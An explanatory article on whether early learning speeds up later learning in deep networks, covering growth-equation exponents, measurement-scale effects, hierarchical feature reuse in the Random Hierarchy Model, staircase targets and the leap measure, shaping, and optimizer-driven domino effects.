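# Whether capability gains compound: how early learning affects later learning speed in deep networks

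## What would it mean for learning to compound?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses examples to train artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. These networks tend to learn simple patterns first and build more complicated ones out of them. How fast AI can improve depends partly on whether what a network has already learned helps it learn the next thing faster. If it does, and the resulting gains speed up learning further, then learning compounds, like interest in a savings account. Earlier training can also help in more limited ways, and researchers often describe all of these effects as "faster" learning.

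### How a network learns

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and a deep network has many of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A feature is a pattern in the data that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge in a photograph. The network's features together make up its representation.

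Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on a small batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A long run repeats this training step many thousands of times.

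Language models take in text as tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes as words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0.

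Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses broad data, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that the usual supervised form of fine-tuning has the same next-token objective as pretraining, so only the data change. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. At each switch, a researcher can ask whether the earlier stage sped up learning in the later one.

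### A head start, a rate gain and compounding

Learning speed here means how much a chosen measure improves per unit of further training, counted in steps, tokens or compute (the number of arithmetic operations performed). Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on learning another. *Transfer Learning* (Torrey and Shavlik, 2009) describes three ways transfer might improve a learning curve: a higher start, a higher slope, and a higher asymptote, the level at which the curve flattens.

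A higher start with no later change in speed is a head start, and a higher slope is a rate gain. Torrey and Shavlik's figure does not include compounding, which requires learning speed to keep rising as the network learns more. The scores below, which are invented and have no upper limit, follow four networks as they learn the same new task.

| Training steps | No earlier training | Head start | Rate gain | Compounding |
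|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 124 |

At 4,000 steps, the benefit is 20 points in all three cases, so comparing scores only at that point can't distinguish them. The network with a head start improves by 10 points per 1,000 steps, the same as the untrained network. The network with a rate gain improves by a constant 15 points per 1,000 steps. The gains grow only under compounding (4, 8, 16, 32, 64), because each depends on the score already reached.

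So a rate gain is weaker evidence for compounding than it looks. An experiment with one earlier task and one later task can show that learning the first sped up the second. To show compounding, an experiment must also find that learning the second task speeds up a third by still more, and that this pattern continues with later tasks. A short experiment could also miss the effect, because the compounding network is still slightly behind the untrained one at 3,000 steps.

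### The growth equation

A single equation covers a good deal of this ground:

dC/dt = k·C^φ

C is capability on some measure, t is the amount of training, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly existing capability affects the speed of further gains. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that help build better AI systems, analyzes the same equation with a different letter for the exponent.

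The cases are easiest to compare through doubling times. With k = 1 and a starting capability of 1, they come out as follows.

| φ | C after training t | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When φ is below 0, learning slows as capability rises. At φ = 0, learning speed is constant and the curve is a straight line. When φ is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. At φ = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of training.

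Above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. In the bottom row, 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... approaches 1, and the formula gives an infinite capability at t = 1. Forethought doubts that anyone working on such models expects the real quantity to become infinite; some limit that the equation leaves out will prevent it.

Any φ above 0 counts as compounding in the sense that the more the network has learned, the less training each further point takes. Runaway growth usually means a φ of 1 or more, which is a much stronger claim. φ can also change during a real training run. If learning speeds up early on and slows down later, a φ fitted to the early part will predict the later part poorly.

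### The same run in different units

A further serious difficulty is that φ depends on how one measures C. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale. That would make φ equal to 0. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that scale the same programs have improved exponentially, and φ is 1.

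Raising C to a positive power m changes the exponent from φ to 1 + (φ − 1)/m. If a score rises steadily, squaring it changes φ from 0 to ½, while taking its square root changes φ from 0 to −1. The right power can turn any φ below 1 into any other value below 1, so whether learning is speeding up or slowing down depends partly on the scale.

Raising the measure to a power, however, never moves φ from one side of 1 to the other. Forethought makes the broader point that if a measure goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm. The exceptions are pairs of measures in which only one has a ceiling. For example, a system's average time between failures can go to infinity when its percentage of correct answers reaches 100.

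A more common example comes from training runs. Suppose each question in a test has a five-token answer, the model must get all five tokens right, and its loss is the same on each token. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all five right is e^(−5 × loss). The losses below are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Block of training | Loss on the answers | Fall in loss | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Gain |
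|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | | 7 | |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 135 | 85 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 247 | 112 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 368 | 121 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 472 | 104 |

Both columns describe the same network in the same run. Learning slows from the first block if we measure it by loss, but if we measure it by correct answers, it accelerates for four blocks and then begins to slow.

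The same issue is central to disputes over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, while the underlying loss falls smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism formally: the result of a test that reports only whether a hidden score has passed a threshold can jump even when the hidden score rises gradually.

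This does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the squared error of its probabilities. Both improved markedly when the pretraining loss dropped below a certain level, as accuracy did. A claim that learning accelerates therefore needs to specify the measure used, and it is more convincing when the acceleration appears on several measures.

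### How studies measure learning speed

Many experiments count the **steps to a threshold**. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a single trial. An ordinary language model had a loss of about 3.633 after 25,000 steps. Another model trained on an artificial grammar for 500 steps first, then reached the same loss after about 15,755 ordinary steps. Counting the 500 grammar steps, it needed 35% fewer steps.

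That figure alone doesn't show whether the second model learned faster or only started from a better place. In the invented scores for the four networks, the untrained network takes 4,000 steps to reach 40 points, the one with a head start takes 2,000, and the one with a rate gain takes about 2,670. The network with a head start therefore appears to have sped up the most, even though its learning speed did not change.

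Moving the threshold distinguishes a head start from a rate gain. If the straight lines continue to 100 points, the head start still saves 2,000 steps, now out of 10,000, while the rate gain still saves a third. The saving measured at one threshold can also vary between runs. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar calculation for three runs of each set-up, and in some set-ups one run showed a saving while another showed a loss or almost no saving.

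A measure of compounding also has to either count or ignore the earlier training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes "weak transfer", which ignores that training, from "strong transfer", which counts it. The choice hardly matters when the earlier training is 500 steps on an artificial grammar, but for a full pretraining run it can reverse the conclusion about whether earlier training sped up learning overall.

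The **area under the loss curve** summarizes the whole course of learning, not just the point where the loss crosses a threshold. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured its loss every 95 steps. A smaller area means the loss fell sooner.

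However, an area combines starting level and slope. In the invented scores, where a larger area is better, the head start has twice as much area over the first 4,000 steps as no earlier training, the rate gain has one and a half times as much, and compounding has the least of all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses an area for a different purpose. It takes only the part above the final loss as an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed, so a larger area means more learning.

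Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured **data saved**. They fine-tuned text-pretrained models on Python code and worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to match the loss. In one case, it would have needed about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. Because they trained each model until it stopped improving, the figure doesn't measure how many training steps were saved. Telling a head start from a rate gain also requires varying the size of the dataset, because a pure head start would save a fixed amount of data, while a pure rate gain would save an amount proportional to the data used.

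The **slope per tenfold of compute** is the measure that best separates learning speed from the level of performance. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. For each RL run, they plotted the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt against the logarithm of RL compute and fitted a straight line. The fit gives separate numbers for the level at a fixed amount of compute and for the slope. Even a steep slope on such a plot describes learning that slows per unit of compute, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

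A score with a ceiling can distort the slope. A model that improves from 95% to 98% gains 3 points and removes 60% of its remaining errors, while one that improves from 50% to 60% gains 10 points but removes only 20% of its errors. On Shen and colleagues' easy puzzles, the strongest models scored near the maximum and their fitted slopes shrank. The main analysis used puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which no model had come near to mastering.

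A real slowdown can also be misleading. Most learning curves flatten, so a network with a head start may begin on the flatter part, where an untrained network would also learn slowly once it got there. Comparing the two networks' learning speeds at the same score, rather than at the same training step, avoids blaming earlier training for this slowdown.

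## How do deep networks build complex features from simple ones?

If earlier learning speeds up later learning in a deep network, the most likely reason is that the network reuses features. In an image classifier, layers near the input respond to edges. Later layers combine edges into eyes, ears and noses, and layers after that combine those parts into a face. This arrangement is called a hierarchical representation. A layer that detects faces can use the eye and nose detectors in earlier layers instead of starting again from pixels.

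In language, letters similarly form words, words form phrases, and phrases form sentences. Suppose a network learns that "the old dog" and "my sister" are both noun phrases, and that "fell asleep" and "left early" are both verb phrases. It can then learn one rule for combining the two kinds. With 100 phrases of each kind, it has 200 phrases and one rule to learn, while a network that treated each sentence as a separate fact would have to learn 10,000 sentences.

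### What trained networks show

Studies from 2017 and 2018 found that a network's layers settle in order from input to output. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, connected this to the known pattern that networks learn easy examples before hard ones. Their measure, prediction depth, is the layer at which a trained network's answer is effectively fixed.

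To find an image's prediction depth, they recorded every layer's output for all the training images. At each layer, they then looked up the 30 training images whose outputs were most similar to that of the given image, and took the most common class among them as that layer's guess. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where the guess matches the network's final answer and still matches it at every later layer.

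Clear, typical images had low prediction depths, while for confusing or mislabelled ones the network often didn't settle on an answer until its last layers. The network also tended to settle on its final answer earlier in training for images with low depths. In one type of network, the correlation between an image's prediction depth and when it was learned ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 across four sets of images.

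Baldock and colleagues also randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Early in training, the networks put the mislabelled photographs in their true classes, and only later did they memorize the false labels. The layers of the trained networks followed the same order, with early layers grouping these photographs by their true class and late layers grouping them by their false label.

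All of this evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns the order of learning. It doesn't show that learning the easy images made the hard ones quicker to learn. To test that, researchers need data whose simple and complex features they know in advance.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built such data in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* using a set of artificial grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each grammar rewrites a class label step by step into a string of symbols. The network must learn to predict the label from the string without being shown the intermediate steps.

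Five numbers define a grammar. It has n_c classes and L levels of rules, and each level has v symbols. Every rule replaces one symbol with s symbols from the level below, so s is the branching factor. Each symbol has m alternative rules, and the m strings they produce are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. The small grammar below, made up for illustration, has two classes, two levels, v = 3, s = 2 and m = 3.

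| Symbol | Its three synonyms |
|---|---|
| Class A | PQ, PR, QR |
| Class B | PP, QP, RQ |
| P | aa, bc, cb |
| Q | ab, ba, cc |
| R | ac, bb, ca |

To generate an example of class A, we pick one of its rules at random, say PR. We then pick a rule for P, say bc, and one for R, say ca. The network receives the string "bcca" and the label A. No pair appears in two rows at the same level, so a reader who knows the grammar can always work back from the string to the class. In the actual model, a computer draws the rules at random under the same restriction.

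Each string has length d = s^L, or 4 here. Each class has m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)) different strings, or 27 here, for a total of 54. These numbers grow very quickly as L increases.

### Why depth saves so much data

A shallow network has no intermediate layer to store the fact that "aa", "bc" and "cb" all mean P. Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks learned the task only after training on a large fraction of all possible strings. Networks whose layers outnumbered the grammar's levels needed about n_c·m^L examples.

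The gap is easiest to see when m = 4, s = 2, and there are four symbols at each level and four classes. Each of the m^(s^L) possible strings then belongs to some class.

| Levels (L) | String length | All possible strings, 4^(2^L) | Examples a deep network needs, 4 × 4^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | about 4.3 billion | 1,024 |

With three levels, the deep network needs about 0.4% of the possible strings. Adding a fourth level multiplies the number it needs by 4 and the number of possible strings by 65,536. The formula for deep networks is accurate only for large m, so the numbers in the last column are rough estimates.

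The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many images a network needs to learn from real photographs. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, which gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images. This is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them, so the agreement is only weak support for the model.

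### How a network finds the synonyms

The network never sees the symbols P, Q and R, but it can discover them because synonyms have the same relationship to the label. In the small grammar, nine strings start with "aa", and six of them belong to class A. The same is true of "bc" and "cb". Half of the strings that start with one of Q's pairs belong to class A, and none of the strings that start with one of R's pairs do. Anyone who counts how often each opening pair occurs with each class can therefore sort the nine pairs into three groups without seeing the rules.

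Gradient descent does something very similar. Cagnetta and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer network that receives only one such group of symbols as input. In the first training step, the weights for a group change according to how often it has occurred with each class, compared with chance. The weights for synonyms change in nearly the same way, so the network starts to respond to them similarly.

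The counts are reliable only if the training set is large enough. In the three-level grammar with m = 4 from the table above, 4³ = 64 equally likely sequences of choices lead from a given class to the pair at a particular position. They are spread over 16 possible pairs, or about four for each pair. A random count with an average of 4 typically varies by about 2, so the signal is that a typical pair is about 50% more or less common in one class than in the average class.

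A training set of 256 examples contains about four examples of each pair in each class, so chance also makes those counts vary by about 50%, and the signal is hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,024 examples, there are about 16 of each, and the chance variation falls to 25%. In general, signal and noise are equal when the training set has n_c·m^L examples, which is also the amount of data the deep networks needed in the experiments.

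Once the network treats synonyms alike, the 54 four-letter strings in the small grammar reduce to six two-symbol strings: PQ, PR and QR for class A, and PP, QP and RQ for class B. Before that point, the evidence for each combination is spread over nine spellings. In the grammar with m = 4, a pair of symbols one level above the letters has 16 spellings, and a pair two levels above has 4,096. So in practice the network can detect the higher rules only after it has learned the lower ones.

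To check that networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced parts of the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's response changed. The responses changed a lot when the network was trained on little data, but became almost insensitive to the swaps at about n_c·m^L examples, which is also when the test error fell. Deeper layers became insensitive to higher-level synonyms.

Two control experiments support this account. In one, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed the correlation between the lower-level symbols and the label. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible strings. In the other, they trained deep networks in a "lazy" regime, in which the features hardly change from their random starting values, and the networks again needed an exponentially large amount of data. So besides being deep, a network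 must be able to learn the lower-level features, and those features must correlate with the label.

### What each new level costs

In the classification task, the label is at the top of the hierarchy, so the lowest rules are the hardest to detect. Each level between a symbol and the label adds a random choice among m synonyms, which weakens the signal by a factor of √m. In the grammar with m = 4, the bottom level needs about 256 examples, the middle level about 64 and the top level about 16.

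A training set large enough to learn the bottom level is therefore more than enough to learn the others. Cagnetta and colleagues did find that networks learned all the levels at the same training-set size. As a result, the test error stays high until the network has enough data to learn the lowest features, and then it falls quickly.

Generative models learn without labels by predicting some parts of the data from other parts, as language models do with the next token. Symbols close together often share a low-level parent, so they are strongly correlated. Symbols further apart may be related only through a high-level rule, with many random choices in between, which weakens their correlation. The network therefore learns the rules in order from the lowest level to the highest.

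Learning the rules at level l, counting from the bottom, takes about m^(l+1) examples, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every level. If m = 4 and we leave out that factor, the first five levels need 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 examples. Each new level takes four times as much data as the one before, even though the network already knows everything below it. Three quarters of the data used to learn all five levels is needed for the fifth.

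The number of levels learned therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is slower than the growth equation predicts for any fixed φ, because each additional level divides the learning speed by m.

As before, the growth pattern depends on the unit used to measure progress. A rule at level l covers a span of s^l symbols. With s = 2 and m = 4, each new level doubles the span and quadruples the data required, so the span grows with the square root of the data and φ is −1. With s = 4 and m = 2, each level quadruples the span but only doubles the data, so the span grows with the square of the data. This growth is accelerating, with φ = ½. Real text and images have no obvious values of s and m, so we can't use the model to determine which case is closer to the truth.

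Lower-level features still make the upper levels much faster to learn. In the three-level classification task, a network without them would have to learn the top rules from raw strings, which would take thousands of examples instead of 256. Even with these features, the network takes longer to learn each level than the one before. In the terms used earlier, reusing features produces a large rate gain but no compounding when measured in levels.

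There is evidence for this order of learning outside the classification task. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) showed that networks trained to predict the last token of a string learn the hidden structure level by level. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) extends this result to diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise from corrupted examples. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), also reports tests on real text and photographs, in which the generated samples stayed coherent over longer distances as training went on.

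### Proofs that gradient descent can do this

The n_c·m^L formula came from experiments and an approximate calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep network trained by gradient descent can learn these grammars with roughly m^L examples. The claim that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples is still a conjecture supported by experiments.

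The training procedure differs from the usual one because it trains the layers one at a time. It trains the bottom layer to predict the label directly from the first s symbols of the string, fixes that layer, then trains the next one on its output, and continues upwards. Each stage is a simple curve-fitting problem with a single best solution. The main difficulty of the proof is showing that small errors in one layer don't grow as they pass through the next.

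The proof also assumes that the network's structure matches the grammar, with one layer per level and inputs grouped in blocks of s. It requires that no block be too rare, and that blocks that are not synonyms differ enough in how they relate to the label. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules usually meet this last condition, at least for certain combinations of m, s, v and L.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a similar result for a broader class of problems. Each example can have many labels, and each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. For a photograph, the labels might range from "curved line" through "wheel" to "car". Training does not require information about which labels are the simple ones. The network is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and it is again trained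 one layer at a time.

In this proof, when the network first predicts a simple label correctly, the prediction may not yet be clear-cut enough for the next level to build on, so several more layers have to sharpen it. A feature can therefore give correct answers before it is clear-cut enough to speed up later learning.

The strongest assumption is that every training example comes with all of its labels. Daniely acknowledges that real datasets usually give each example only one, such as "dog" without "animal". He suggests that the internet as a whole might supply labels at every level of difficulty, which would help explain the success of language models, but the theorem does not depend on this hypothesis.

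*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary training with a simpler procedure that can be analyzed. Each layer takes the output of the layer below, uses only simple statistics to find the features most strongly correlated with the label, and passes them on through a random non-linear function. The procedure approximates the early part of gradient descent when the layers are trained one by one and the starting weights are very small.

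In this procedure, a feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise in the training data. The Random Hierarchy Model has the same condition, but here it can be tested on real images too. Dandi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and predicted how many images it would take to learn each feature. The features emerged at close to the predicted numbers.

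They also calculated how many examples a hierarchy can save in an artificial task with d inputs. A method with fixed features needs on the order of d⁴ examples before it beats guessing. In the version they tested, their procedure needs on the order of d^2.5, because it first finds a small set of intermediate features and then uses them to solve an easier problem. For d = 100, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

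### When higher layers improve lower ones

All three analyses rely on training one layer at a time, whereas developers normally train every layer at once. Dandi and colleagues compared the two approaches in a four-layer network. When they trained one layer at a time, each layer learned its features in its own stage and then stayed roughly the same. Those clean stages disappeared when they trained all the layers together.

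Training layer by layer can also fail, as Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed for a different family of hierarchical problems in work that Ren and colleagues discuss. Training a lower layer on its own may cause it to fit parts of the answer that depend on higher-level features, which distorts the features it learns. If that layer is then fixed, the error passes to the layers above and can grow from one layer to the next.

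A small example from curve fitting shows the problem. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 0.3x², for x between 0 and 1. The best straight line through this curve has a slope of 1.3, because it absorbs part of the curved term. If we fix the slope at 1.3 and then add an x² term, the fit can never be exact. If we adjust both terms together, the slope returns to 1 and the fit is exact.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the corresponding process in deep networks backward feature correction. As the higher layers learn their part of the task, they fit what the lower layers had been wrongly fitting, and further training then improves the lower features. Learning complex features can therefore improve the simple features they depend on.

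Backward correction is harder to analyze than layer-by-layer learning. According to Ren and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's proof needs a highly specialized training algorithm. Dandi and colleagues leave backward correction out of their procedure, and say that adding it would bring the theory closer to real networks. Their procedure and the two 2026 proofs therefore describe only how simple features help a network learn complex ones. We can't use them to work out how much faster a network learns when complex features also help it learn simple ones.

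## When does learning an easy pattern speed up a harder one?

To test whether learning an easy pattern speeds up learning a harder one, researchers have to compare training with and without the easy pattern. Theorists have made this comparison most precisely for targets built from products of inputs. Each input is randomly +1 or −1, and the network must predict a number calculated from a few of them.

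### Why a staircase is easier than its top step

Suppose a network with 100 inputs is trained on one of two targets, x1x2x3 or x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Both depend on the same three inputs, which the network has to identify. Gradient descent learns the second target much faster, even though it consists of the first plus two extra terms.

When the target is x1x2x3 alone, no single input helps predict it. Whether x1 is +1 or −1, the product is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half. Knowing both x1 and x2 doesn't help either, because x3 can still flip the sign. By contrast, the longer target averages +1 when x1 is +1 and −1 when x1 is −1, so x1 stands out from the irrelevant inputs immediately.

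The weights show the same difference. A neuron's weights start small and random, with a typical size of 1/√d for d inputs, or 0.1 here. For each term in the target, the gradient on one input's weight is roughly proportional to the product of the weights on the term's other inputs. The table shows the three relevant weights as the network learns the longer target, leaving out constant factors.

| Weight on | Gradient at the start | Once x1's weight is near 1 | Once x2's weight is near 1 too |
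|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | learned | learned |
| x2 | 0.1 | 1 | learned |
| x3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each term the network learns makes the gradient for the next one about ten times larger. If the target is x1x2x3 alone, all three weights start with a gradient of 0.01, and there is no easier term to increase it. The gradient from a single example varies randomly by about 1, so the network needs about (1/0.01)² = 10,000 examples before the signal stands out from the noise.

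Learning the lone product eventually speeds up. If all three weights have size w, the gradient on each is about w², so they follow the growth equation with φ = 2. They barely change for a long time and then grow suddenly, so the loss stays flat and then drops. This growth compounds, but only within a single pattern, and it ends when the weights reach their final size.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) showed this contrast in *The staircase property*, using 30 inputs and products of up to ten of them. A five-layer network learned the full ten-term staircase almost perfectly but, with the same settings, made no real progress on the ten-input product alone. They also tracked how strongly each product was present in the network's output, and the products appeared in order from shortest to longest.

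A target made up of products of inputs has the staircase property if every product of two or more inputs can be turned into another of the target's products by removing one input. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn such targets in time that grows as a power of the number of inputs and products. But the proof covers a specially designed network with random sparse connections, trained layer by layer and one neuron at a time.

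### How large a gap can training cross?

Many targets have only some of the steps. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced a measure for this called the leap. To calculate it for ±1 inputs, we count how many new inputs each of the target's products adds, ordering the products so that the largest count is as small as possible. The leap is that largest count.

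The full staircase has a leap of 1, and x1x2x3 alone has a leap of 3. The sum x1 + x1x2x3 + x2x3x4x5x6x7 has a leap of 4, because its second term adds two new inputs and its third adds four, x4 through x7.

Abbe and his co-authors conjecture that a network needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) training steps, with a new example at each step. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total computation is about d^max(leap, 2). For d = 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives these numbers.

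| Target | Leap | Training steps | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | d | 100 |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| Full six-term staircase | 1 | d | 100 |

A single intermediate term therefore cuts the steps needed to learn the six-input product from 10 billion to 10,000. These are order-of-magnitude estimates and don't predict how many steps a particular network will take. The exponent never falls below 1, partly because the noise from all the irrelevant inputs still has to average out.

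Methods with fixed features get no such benefit. Abbe and colleagues show that these methods need about d⁶ examples for each of the three six-input targets, which is about a trillion when d is 100. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, the extra terms help only if the network can change its features in response to them.

The general formula is still a conjecture. The same three researchers had shown earlier that very wide two-layer networks can learn targets with a leap of 1 in about d steps. For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers two-layer networks whose inputs follow a bell curve instead of being ±1, and targets in which each product contains the one before. It also requires a modified training procedure that trains the two layers separately and limits the size of the weights. Even for a leap of 1, the conjecture has to exclude rare targets whose coefficients balance in a way that prevents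 learning.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves similarly. One experiment in the 2023 paper trained both layers at once, using 100 inputs and a target with four products, which in turn added one, four, four and five new inputs. The loss fell in separate drops with plateaus between them. This experiment used only one value of d, so it can't confirm an exponent, but in another set of runs the plateaus became more pronounced as d rose from 50 to 400.

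In a staircase, the network finds each new input in at most about d training steps, however many it has already found. Without the earlier terms, this would take far longer. But the gain doesn't compound, because the time needed per input doesn't fall as the network learns more. The theory also keeps the number of relevant inputs fixed while d grows, so it can't be used to predict whether the hundredth term would take longer than the second. Abbe and colleagues warn that with many relevant inputs, a long product may be hard to fit even after the network has found all the inputs in it.

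The largest gap accounts for most of the total time. Removing x1x2x3 and x1x2x3x4 from the six-term staircase raises the leap from 1 to 3 and the estimate from 100 steps to 10,000. Easy patterns help with hard ones only if the data also contain enough of the patterns in between.

### Training on the parts first

In a staircase, the easy and hard terms are part of the same target. Animal trainers often use a different approach, called shaping, and teach the parts of a complicated task separately before the task itself. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) analyzes a version of this for simple networks trained with reinforcement learning.

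Each part of the task has its own small network, which makes a yes-or-no choice. The full task combines the parts' outputs in a weighted sum, and the learner must discover both the parts and how much weight to give each one. An episode consists of T choices, and the learner receives a reward and updates its weights only if all T are correct.

At the start, each choice has a 50% chance of being right, so only one episode in 2^T earns a reward. For T = 8, that is one in 256. This makes learning very slow at first. Lee and colleagues use T as their measure of difficulty.

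In their approximate formulas, the time to learn each part is proportional to about 2^(T − 2). The time to combine the parts is proportional to about (1/P)^(T − 2), where P is the learner's chance of making a correct choice when it starts on the full task. If P is 0.75 and T is 8, learning each part takes 64 units of time and combining them takes about 6. If T is 12, the times are 1,024 and about 18. So once the learner knows the parts, learning a new combination of them takes relatively little time.

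Lee and colleagues compared this approach with training on the full task from the start. Learning the parts first gave the largest advantage when T was high and the learner's initial guess about the weights was poor. The comparison includes the time spent learning the parts, so it shows strong transfer in the sense used earlier.

Learning the parts first reduces the total learning time, but that time still grows exponentially with T because the time to learn each part does. Two more choices per episode make each part take about four times as long to learn, whether or not the learner will combine the parts later.

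The analysis also found that learning can speed up without shaping. When the learner trained directly on the full task, progress on one part made it learn the others faster, even though the parts shared neither inputs nor weights. Improving at one part makes the whole episode more likely to earn a reward, and each reward updates every part. With eight choices per episode (T = 8), raising the chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 75% raises the share of rewarded episodes from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 10.

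This effect compounds for a while, because more rewards lead to better choices, which earn more rewards. But once almost every episode earns a reward, further progress can't make rewards much more common.

In the model, the parts are independent, each has a separate network, and the full task is only a weighted sum of them. Many real tasks don't fit this structure because they require one step after another or nest smaller tasks inside larger ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that related parts would produce a larger benefit, since learning one could help with the next, but their model doesn't include this case.

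### Finishing one task can free the network for another

Learning on one task can also speed up when the network finishes learning another, even if the two have nothing in common. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s among a few particular input bits was odd or even. One task appeared ten times as often as the other.

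The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task as the common one, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. It improved rapidly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

They attribute it to competition for the optimizer's limited updates. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a task that appears a tenth as often has about a tenth of the influence. Many other optimizers rescale the gradients. The extreme case is SignGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same fixed amount.

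Suppose that on some weight the common task has a gradient of +1 and the rare task has a gradient of −0.1. The total is +0.9, so SignGD takes a full step that benefits the common task and slightly harms the rare one. After the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient is close to zero. The total is now about −0.1, and SignGD takes an equally large step that benefits the rare task.

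To isolate this process, Liu and colleagues built a simplified model of two tasks in which progress on one doesn't affect performance on the other. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare task was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With SignGD, that time levelled off at about twice the time needed for the common task as the rare task became rarer.

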